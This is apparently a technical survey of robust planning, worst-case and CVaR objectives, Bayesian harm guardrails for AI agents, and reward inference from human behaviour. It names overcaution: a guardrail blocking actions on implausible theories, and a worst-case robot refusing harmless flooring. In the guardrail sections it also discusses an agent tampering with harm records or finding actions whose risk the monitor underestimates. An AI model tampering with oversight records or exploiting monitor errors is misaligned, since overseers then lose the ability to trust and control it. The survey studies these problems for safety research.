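Vₙ(s) = maxₐ min_p Σₛ′ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + Vₙ₊₁(s′)]

Here p ranges over P(s, a), r is the immediate reward, and Vₙ₊₁ is the robust value already computed for the next step. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

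Suppose the agent can take a bold or a cautious action, neither of which has an immediate reward. The planner has estimated the probability of each next state, and the uncertainty set allows up to 0.1 of probability to move between these states. To find the worst case, the planner sorts the next states by value and moves 0.1 of probability from the best to the worst.

| Action | Values of next states | Estimated probabilities | Average | Worst-case probabilities | Worst-case average |
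|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10, 6, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Cautious | 7, 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 6.4 |

An ordinary planner takes the bold action, while a robust planner takes the cautious one and assigns the state a value of 6.4. Robust planning takes little extra computation. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact method for sets of this kind, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the input. For sets based on another measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) claims that robustness adds practically no computation.

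The set of plausible models can come from the same data as the estimates. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a confidence region that contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robust policy then achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that confidence.

The region is wide when there is little data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 observations determine one probability to within about 0.14 with 95% confidence. If 1,000 such estimates must all be within the margin at once, the margin grows to 0.23. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) says that confidence regions are often so large that the resulting policies are too cautious.

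### Rectangularity

The independence condition is called rectangularity. In its usual form, the opponent may choose any distribution in P(s, a) for each state and action, regardless of its choices for the others. The planner can then work out the worst case for each action separately, as in the table. Iyengar describes rectangularity as a minimal requirement for the robust version of the backward calculation, but says it is not always appropriate.

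For example, suppose a drone has to deliver a package and return in a steady wind whose direction is unknown. It completes a leg with probability 0.9 if the wind is behind it and 0.6 if the wind is against it. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone has a tailwind on one leg and a headwind on the other, so it completes the trip with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which lowers the worst case to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If a van would succeed with probability 0.5, the robust planner sends the van, even though the drone is more likely to succeed in either wind.

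A rectangular opponent could also choose a different distribution each time a long process returns to the same state. Iyengar finds this especially troublesome when the horizon is infinite, but shows that the effects aren't serious if the agent must use the same rule at every step.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but lets the probabilities for different actions in one state depend on each other. Suppose a prize is behind the left door with probability y and behind the right door with probability 1 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always opens the same door is guaranteed nothing. An agent that tosses a fair coin finds the prize with probability y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2, whatever y is. Randomising never raises the highest expected value under a single known model, but here it raises the guarantee from 0 to 1/2 because the opponent must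 choose y before the coin lands. Under full rectangularity, the opponent can make both doors empty, so the coin doesn't help.

If the uncertainty links different states, the problem becomes much harder. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) restates a theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues that even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when all the numbers are small.

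A variant of the hidden-clause test shows why. Take a logical formula with m clauses, each containing three different variables. The unknown model assigns each variable a probability of being true. The process picks a clause at random, draws its three variables, and pays a reward of 1 if the clause is false. The agent makes no decisions. If the formula can be true, the opponent can set every probability to 0 or 1 to match a solution, and the worst-case reward is 0. If it can't, the worst-case reward is at least 1/m, because some setting of 0s and 1s is always optimal for the opponent, and every such setting leaves at least one clause false. A method that could always compute the worst case could therefore solve an NP-complete problem. Under rectangularity, the opponent could make a variable true in one clause and false in another. The worst case would then always be 0, which is easy to compute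 but does not depend on whether the formula can be true.

Li and colleagues point out that linked uncertainty is common in statistics, because with a lot of data the smallest confidence regions are ellipsoids, which link probabilities across states. A planner can enclose such a region in a larger rectangular set and find the best policy for that set instead. The guarantee still holds, but it may be much lower than necessary. Li and colleagues offer two ways to evaluate a policy without enlarging the set. A randomised search finds the true worst case but is slow, and a faster method has an error that grows as the set becomes less rectangular.

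### Exact solutions for particular sets

For rectangular sets, a planner can approximate the robust value to any chosen accuracy by applying the robust Bellman equation repeatedly. How hard it is to compute the value exactly depends on the shape of the set and on whether the discount factor is fixed.

The simplest uncertainty set, called L∞, lets each probability differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed discount factor, an algorithm can solve problems with these sets exactly in polynomial time. An earlier paper had claimed a polynomial bound without proof, citing a result about two-player games. Asadi and colleagues explain that translating the problem into such a game adds an action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and an L∞ set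 can have exponentially many corners.

*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to L₁ sets, which limit the sum of all the differences. The set in the worked example, with at most 0.1 of probability moved, is an L₁ set. The paper also shows that L₂ sets, which limit straight-line distance, lead to an unsolved problem even if the agent has no choice of actions. The opponent's best choice then involves square roots, so an exact answer may require deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for this problem or shown that it is in NP.

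*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies sets of plausible models defined by any list of linear constraints. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for these sets would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs for which no such algorithm is known.

| Uncertainty set | Exact problem |
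|---|---|
| Rectangular, L₁ or L∞ | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |
| Rectangular, linear constraints | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor; otherwise in NP and at least as hard as parity games |
| Rectangular, L₂ | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots |
| s-rectangular, linear constraints | In PSPACE |
| Linked across states, linear constraints | Strongly NP-hard, even for one fixed policy |

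All these results assume that the agent sees the current state and that the description lists every state. When states are hidden or the description is compact, robust planning is at least as hard as ordinary planning, because an ordinary MDP or POMDP is a robust one whose uncertainty set contains a single model.

### Robust Sparse Sampling

When there are too many states to list, a planner can combine the robust equation with sparse sampling. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Robust Sparse Sampling. The algorithm builds the same tree of simulated futures as sparse sampling, but at each action it estimates a worst-case average instead of an ordinary one.

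Suppose there is a failure state with a value of 0, and the true probabilities can differ from the simulator's by moving up to a fraction ρ of the total. The worst case moves that fraction from the best outcomes to failure. The planner can estimate the worst-case value by sorting its sampled values, counting the best fraction ρ as 0, and averaging the result. For example, if ten samples have the values 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ordinary average is 5. If ρ is 0.2, the 9 and the 8 count as 0, and the average falls to 3.3.

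Shazman and colleagues prove that the policy's robust value comes as close as desired to the best possible if the tree is deep enough and has enough samples. As with ordinary sparse sampling, the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon, and the sorting adds little to it.

They tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross an 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4, but near the holes the planner's simulator overstates this probability by ρ. Each result is an average discounted return over 1,000 runs, with a standard error of about 0.01.

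| Error near the holes (ρ) | Robust Sparse Sampling | Ordinary sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Ordinary sparse sampling with a correct simulator scored 0.249. The robust planner recovered only part of the score lost by using the wrong simulator, and at ρ = 0.1 its advantage was within the margin of error. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary planner when the unmodelled noise was low and better when it was high.

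These experiments don't test the theorem directly. The FrozenLake trees were three steps deep, with 50 samples per action, while the theorem's formula requires 339 steps for an error of 0.1. The test was also favourable to the robust planner, because Shazman and colleagues gave it the correct size of the simulator's error and used the worst-case average only in the states where the simulator was wrong. They acknowledge that this size is often hard to estimate in real applications.

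### The worst case over value hypotheses

The same rule can apply to uncertainty about what is valuable. In the earlier example with two value hypotheses, acting is worth +10 or −20, refraining is worth 0, and asking first is worth +9 or −1. If the uncertainty set contains both hypotheses, the guaranteed values of these options are −20, 0 and −1. The robust choice is therefore to refrain, even though asking first has a 70% chance of gaining 9, a 30% chance of losing 1, and an expected value of 6.

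The robust planner would make the same choice if the probability of hypothesis 2 were one in a million, because the worst case does not depend on how likely each model is. Robust planning changes the objective as well as the computation. Even with unlimited computing power, the planner would still refrain here, because it maximises worst-case value instead of expected value.

A decision-maker who wants protection only from errors in the probabilities, not from every bad outcome, can use a smaller set. Suppose they are sure only that the probability p of hypothesis 1 is between 0.5 and 0.9. Asking first has an expected value of 10p − 1, which is at least 4. The expected value of acting could be as low as −5, so asking is now the robust choice. This holds as long as the lowest probability in the range is between 0.1 and 0.95.

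### CVaR and soft-robust objectives

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is less extreme than the worst case because it averages the results over a stated worst fraction of cases. If Z is the result and q is the fraction, it equals

CVaR(Z) = max_b [b − E(max(b − Z, 0)) / q]

where b can be any number and E stands for the expected value. With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q falls, it approaches the worst case.

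Lobo and colleagues apply CVaR to models. They first compute a policy's expected value under each model, which averages out good and bad luck within that model, and then average these values over the worst fraction of models. Their soft-robust objective is a weighted mix of this average and the mean over all models. Planners of hydropower systems use a similar mix of mean and CVaR, but apply it to outcomes instead of models.

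In the example, hypothesis 2 has probability 0.3, so it makes up exactly the worst 30% of cases for both acting and asking.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR (worst 30%) | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −20 | −9.5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |

Asking first scores highest under the equal mix. With a weight w on CVaR, asking is worth 6 − 7w, so it beats refraining as long as w is below 6/7, or about 86%. Under CVaR alone, asking beats refraining once the fraction used to compute CVaR rises above one third.

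Lobo and colleagues prove that a soft-robust objective is a worst case over a limited range of probabilities for the models. In this example, the equal mix lets the probability of hypothesis 2 rise from 0.3 to at most 0.65, where asking is worth 0.35 × 9 − 0.65 × 1 = 2.5, as in the table. Choosing the weight and the fraction therefore sets the size of an uncertainty set.

A common alternative is the percentile criterion, which maximises the value that a policy reaches with a stated probability. At 70%, acting scores 10, asking 9 and refraining 0, so the criterion selects acting. The loss of 20 does not affect the choice because it falls in the remaining 30%. Lobo and colleagues object that the criterion ignores both the mean and the size of the losses beyond the cut-off.

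Finding the best soft-robust policy is NP-hard. The hardness result that Lobo and colleagues cite holds even when all the weight is on the mean, because a single policy has to do well on average across several models. They give an exact integer-programming method for finding deterministic policies in small problems, and approximate the objective with a robust MDP in larger ones.

Some later methods assume that the true model is unknown but fixed, whereas many earlier ones in effect allow it to change at every step. In cancer treatment, for example, a patient's state after one dose of chemotherapy gives information about how they respond to the drug. A planner that assumes the patient's response changes at random with each dose can't use this information.

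The fixed model also helps with the optimizer's curse. Lobo and colleagues prove that maximising the mean over the correct posterior removes the curse, as Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction does. If the objective also puts some weight on CVaR, the true value is on average at least as high as the estimate.

### Ties between robust policies

Sometimes many policies have the same guarantee. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in the first state, where it earns nothing, and earns 1 for each step it spends in the second. One action reaches the second state with probability x and the other with probability 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case x is 0 and the agent never reaches the second state, so every policy is robust, with a guarantee of 0.

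The second action is still the better choice. If x is 0.25 and the discount factor is 0.9, the second action is worth 4.5 and the first about 2.9. Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They look for a policy that has the highest guarantee and that no other policy strictly dominates. For s-rectangular sets, they prove that such a policy always exists and that finding it takes only slightly more computation than finding any robust policy.

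They argue that many environments aren't opponents. Wind, for instance, doesn't respond to a drone's policy, so a planner has reason to care about models other than the worst one. But their rule applies only to policies that tie for the highest guarantee. It doesn't help with the value hypotheses above, because refraining alone has the highest guarantee, 0. Asking first has a guarantee of −1, so it is ruled out whatever it might gain.

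### Models outside the set

A robust guarantee covers only the models in the uncertainty set. If the robot's designers had allowed success probabilities from 0.89 to 0.91, the planner would have guaranteed at least a 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.31, probability of ten successful moves. The true probability is 0.28, so the guarantee would have been false. A 95% confidence region has up to a 5% chance of missing the true model, even if its statistical assumptions hold.

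The measure of distance also determines which events the set can include. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) compares several measures. Total variation measures how much probability has to move, so a set based on it can give some probability to a transition that has never appeared in the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses the ratio of the new probability to the estimated one. If the estimate is 0, any positive probability makes the divergence infinite, so no set of this kind includes the transition, however large its radius. A planner that estimates probabilities by counting past events gives unseen events an estimate of 0, so a Kullback-Leibler set doesn't protect it against them.

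Even a total variation set can only move probability between listed states, so a larger radius gives no protection from a disaster that nobody thought of. Importance sampling has the same limitation. A very large radius also makes the guarantee less useful, because at the maximum radius any action may lead to any listed state, and the worst case then distinguishes between actions only by their immediate rewards.

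## Bounds over uncertain theories and values

A robust guarantee is only as good as its uncertainty set, which a Bayesian agent can build from its data by keeping the theories that still have enough posterior probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm could be too high. Harm can be any yes-or-no event that the designers specify. A theory is a complete account of how the observations arise and gives every action a probability of harm.

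### The committee argument

Suppose ten theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Under nine of them, an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and under the tenth it has a 50% chance. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with an average above 10% will allow this one, even though the chance of harm is 50% if the tenth theory is correct. The highest of the ten estimates can't be below the true probability, because one of the ten theories is correct.

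This is the worst-case rule from robust planning, and it lets a single implausible theory rule out every option. Bengio and colleagues therefore take each theory's posterior probability into account.

### Independent data

Their first result covers observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It assumes that the theories can be listed, that no two are the same distribution, and that the true one has a positive prior. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior of the true theory tends to 1.

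For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior probability by the probability of harm the theory predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, this cautious theory's predicted probability of harm is at least the true probability, because once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

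The guardrail can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.1. Multiplying each posterior by its predicted probability of harm gives 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail picks the rival and reports a risk of 10% when the true risk is 50%. If more data raise the true theory's posterior to 0.6, the products become 0.3 and 0.04, and the guardrail reports 50%. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether the guardrail has reached that point.

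### Dependent data

An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so they are rarely independent, and the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1. But it is unlikely to fall very far. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent assigns a prior of 1/2 to that theory and 1/2 to the theory that the coin always lands heads. Tails would raise the true theory's posterior to 1, and heads would lower it to 1/3. The reciprocal of the posterior is then 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its average is 2, the same as before the toss.

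In general, this reciprocal never rises on average when the data come from the true theory. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the posterior of the true theory then has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. This leads to a weak bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ at all times and for all actions:

P(harm) ≤ maxᵢ [posterior(i) × P(harm | theory i)] / (δ × prior of the true theory)

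If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01, the bound divides by 10⁻⁸. It is then below 1, and so informative, only if each theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory is below 10⁻⁸. For a theory with a posterior of 1/2, the probability of harm would have to be below 2 in 100 million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far above 1.

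The stronger bound avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a running total of the posteriors. It retains each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total up to and including that theory, then uses the highest probability of harm among the retained theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
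|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2% |
| C | 0.07 | 0.07 | 10% |
| D | 0.03 | 0.03 | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail retains theories A and B and reports a risk of 2%. With α = 0.05 it also retains C and reports 10%, and with α = 0.01 it retains all four and reports 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest risk under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true risk.

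The true theory's prior still matters because it limits α. If that prior is one in a million and δ = 0.01, α has to be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory with a posterior of about 10⁻⁸ can block an action. If the leading theory has a posterior of 1/2, the set could contain about 69 million theories. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior and have to assume a lower limit.

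Evidence can shrink the set of theories quickly. If a rival theory gives each observation half the probability that the true theory does, its weight relative to the true theory falls by a factor of 10⁸ within 27 observations. But a theory that matches the true one on everything observed so far, and predicts disaster only for an action nobody has tried, loses no weight. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem.

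A small α helps if the agent could tamper with the records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "the records show harm" are different theories that fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably retain both. If tampering itself counts as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before false records start to favour the wrong theory.

### The exploding bandit

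Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit, a gambling machine with ten arms that pay random rewards. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see, but the list of features that pay is hidden. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward to expect from the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms that pay best are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

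There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. The experiment compared guardrails based on the cautious theory, the cautious set and the ordinary posterior average with one that used the true probabilities, which the others did not have.

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't keep the total risk low over many actions. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk. If every pull has a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

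The cautious set behaved as the theory suggests when α was near 0 or 1. Near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. Near 1, it blocked few actions and deaths were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The cautious-theory guardrail assumes independent data, which was false here. It was about as restrictive as the cautious set with a low α.

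Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 99% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00001. When α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing, and only experiments show how well the guardrail performs.

In a separate test, an agent pulled arms at random with no blocking and no explosions. For larger values of α, the cautious set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But when a pull's true risk was 50%, the estimate was usually too low at large α. The estimates did well overall because of less dangerous pulls, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

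### Approximating the posterior

A computer can easily keep track of 1,024 hypotheses, but for realistic theories it has to approximate the posterior, and even approximating it is NP-hard in general. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities quickly. They expect the cautious set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. Sampling could easily miss a theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁸, just as it misses rare disasters.

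An agent that searches for actions that pass the check may find those whose risk the network underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, but now the error can let a dangerous action through. Two other open problems are that a full theory of the evidence may be too large to work with, and that someone has to turn a written description of harm into an event that can be assigned probabilities.

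Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. They describe a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. This prediction is a posterior average, which can be too low, as in the committee example. The paper's guarantee is also relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that the posterior underestimates.

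The 2026 theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that systematically underestimates harm. It groups possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the true posterior. If at most a fraction R of each group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies this fraction by at most C, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

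The proof is a short sum, so the conclusion depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. To suggest how small R might be, they imagine a chatbot that can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor makes 10,000 separate mistakes. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single shared flaw, such as a tendency to overlook slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once.

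Even with a perfect posterior, limiting how much each answer raises the risk of harm doesn't limit the total increase. If the effects add up, a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 together multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as an extra assumption. They also call the posterior an idealised, intractable target and leave quantifying the error from limited computation to future work.

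*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a different response to uncertainty, in which an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's average loss relative to the best mentor tends to zero, and guarantees that the agent's own optimising policy won't cause any given simply described event before a mentor does. It leaves computable approximations to future work.

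*CIVeX* (2026) applies something close to the committee argument to language agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as restarting a service. The agent has several candidate causal graphs, or diagrams of what affects what. It acts only if the lower confidence limit on the action's benefit is at least zero under every graph. If the true graph is a candidate and each limit has 95% confidence, the probability that the agent acts and does harm is at most 5%, however many graphs there are, because a harmful action would have to pass the test under the true graph. The share of the agent's actions that do harm can be higher than 5%. If it acts in 10% of cases, up to half of its actions could do harm.

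### Inferring rewards from people

The same methods can apply to value hypotheses, but the agent can't observe the true reward function and has to infer it from what people do or say. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, infers it from demonstrations. The method models a person as choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value under the person's reward function and β measures how reliably they choose well. With β = 2, a person choosing between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0 picks the better one about 88% of the time.

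Markov chain Monte Carlo uses this assumption to draw samples from the posterior. The program repeatedly proposes a small change to a reward function, compares how well the old and new versions explain the demonstrations, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the comparison. Over a long run, it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. But each proposal requires the values of optimal behaviour, so the program must solve a planning problem each time. At an hour per problem, 100,000 proposals would take more than 11 years.

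Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. The agent treats the reward function it is given as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the function leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind, but not necessarily elsewhere. If the designer thought only about grass and dirt, the value of lava remains uncertain under the posterior, and an agent that plans for the worst case avoids lava.

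Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed the planning step. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses comparisons between demonstrations. If a reward function gives demonstrations A and B total rewards of R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)))

Suppose β is 1 and a candidate gives A a total of 2 and B a total of −1. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is 95%. For a candidate with the opposite signs, it is 5%, so one observed preference for A shifts the odds toward the first candidate by a factor of about 20.

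Brown and colleagues speed this up further by first training a neural network to summarise each game screen as a short list of features, then keeping the network fixed. A reward function is a list of weights on these features. The program adds up the features of each demonstration once, so it can test a new list of weights with a few multiplications. It drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. They used the method to learn Atari games without access to the score, and report results as good as or better than those of leading methods that learn only one reward function.

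The samples also give a lower bound on the value of a policy. The program computes the policy's expected return under every sampled reward function and sorts the results. With 100,000 samples, the 5,000th lowest is approximately a 95% lower bound. A policy with a high average but a very low bound may be exploiting an error in the inferred rewards, and Brown and colleagues suggest using the bounds to detect this. However, the 95% confidence assumes that the preference formula is right and that some weighting of the network's fixed features can express the true reward function. The second assumption fails if those features leave out something people care about.

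### Choosing a policy for many reward functions

Judging a policy is easier than finding a good one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose BROIL, a method that chooses the policy that maximises a weighted mix of the mean and CVaR over the sampled reward functions. They object to pure worst-case planning because a robot might, for instance, refuse to cross a new patch of red flooring in case it is lava.

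Suppose crossing the patch saves the robot 2 units. In 999 of 1,000 sampled reward functions, crossing has no other effect, but in the remaining one it also incurs a penalty of 100.

| Criterion | Value of crossing | Value of avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.9 | 0 |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Worst case | −98 | 0 |

Crossing scores higher than avoiding the patch under any mix of the mean and this CVaR, but lower under the worst-case rule. With CVaR over the worst 1%, crossing is worth −8, so the choice would depend on the weights given to the mean and CVaR.

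Linear programming solves BROIL in polynomial time if the agent knows the transition probabilities and can list the states. This is possible because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies don't depend on the reward function, so the same set works for every sampled reward function. The similar soft-robust problem that Lobo and colleagues studied is NP-hard because the transition probabilities are uncertain too, so the frequencies change from model to model. BROIL also needs no rectangularity assumption.

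This speed depends on the agent not learning any more about the reward function while it acts. Otherwise the problem would be a POMDP.

BROIL can also score a policy by how much better or worse it does than the demonstrator under each reward function. This helps if some sampled function gives every policy a terrible score. That function would dominate the ordinary CVaR even though no choice of policy could improve the result, whereas the comparison subtracts the demonstrator's own bad score. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and unknown transition probabilities by improving a policy in small steps.

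### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same kind of preference formula to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns a reward function from the comparisons, and training adjusts the language model to score well on it. Usually the network represents a single reward function, which discards the uncertainty that Bayesian REX keeps. Some researchers train several reward networks and penalise answers that the networks disagree about. This takes much less computation than sampling a full posterior, but five equally weighted networks can't represent a value hypothesis with a probability of 1%.

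LawZero's 2026 design treats some of the uncertainty about values as uncertainty about what words mean. The designers describe a harmful event in a sentence, and the posterior covers the different ways to read it. An action that is harmful under one plausible reading gets a higher estimated probability of harm. But the guardrail averages over the readings, so one with a probability of 5% can add at most 5 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to people. They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want.

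### Behaviour does not determine values

All these methods assume something about how people's values lead to their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone can't justify any such assumption. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the policy, not the reward function or planner that produced it.

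Someone who eats chocolate every afternoon may like chocolate and be good at getting what they like. They may instead hate it and be consistently bad at avoiding what they hate, or have no preferences and eat it out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

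Bayes' rule can't separate explanations that give every observation the same probability, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. The preference formula in Bayesian REX has this ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and the reward function leaves every predicted probability the same. Brown and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that β isn't negative, which means that people tend to prefer what is better for them.

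Worst-case planning doesn't help either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, if every reward function is possible, every policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward function.

Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior is not enough to identify their values. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any combination of planner and reward function that produces the person's policy must contain enough information to generate that policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Pairing "always follow this policy" with "nothing matters" adds almost nothing to that minimum, so it is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account that separates the person's wants from their mistakes contains more information. If it is 100 bits longer, a prior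 that halves with each bit makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely than the simpler explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a little extra code, so the opposite of the true values is about as simple as the true values.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest because program length depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that in a contrived language, the realistic account could be the shortest program. They limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

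Another reply is to narrow down the possible planners by assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, so that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Mindermann and Armstrong respond that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they reject. Owain Evans and colleagues have tried a more modest approach, which is to list specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer them together with the person's preferences. This can work if the list is right, but behaviour alone doesn't determine which tendencies belong on it.

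People could also say what they want, but speech is behaviour too, so the agent has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. Bengio and colleagues' predictor treats a statement such as "torture is wrong" as evidence that someone said it, and they don't claim that the predictor will converge on moral truth.

Mindermann and Armstrong propose building in normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or planners that observation can't supply. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. A weak assumption, such as that people usually choose the better of two simple options, would rule out the person who hates chocolate but always eats it.

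Neither more observation nor more computing power would settle harder cases. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may value smoking more than the extra years of life, or may value the years more but lack self-control. If the agent gives these explanations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and both fit everything the smoker does and says equally well, those probabilities will not change. More computing power would let the agent estimate each policy's expected value more accurately, but the estimate would still depend on those probabilities.

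## Hierarchical models: savings, losses and experiments

When computation is the main obstacle to planning, a hierarchy can reduce the amount needed. "Hierarchical" has two meanings in this field. Hierarchical planning groups single steps into longer subtasks, such as "go to the station", and searches for a plan made of them. A hierarchical statistical model estimates many related quantities together, such as the values of a thousand people, by treating them as members of one population.

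### Planning with routines

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps, and the result of every action is certain. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible sequences of actions. If the agent instead chooses among four routines of five steps each, it makes only four choices, which gives 4⁴ = 256 plans. Building the routines first by trying all 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences for each one adds 4,096 evaluations. The total is 4,352, about 250 million times fewer than the full search. If the same routines suit the next problem, solving it takes only 256 evaluations.

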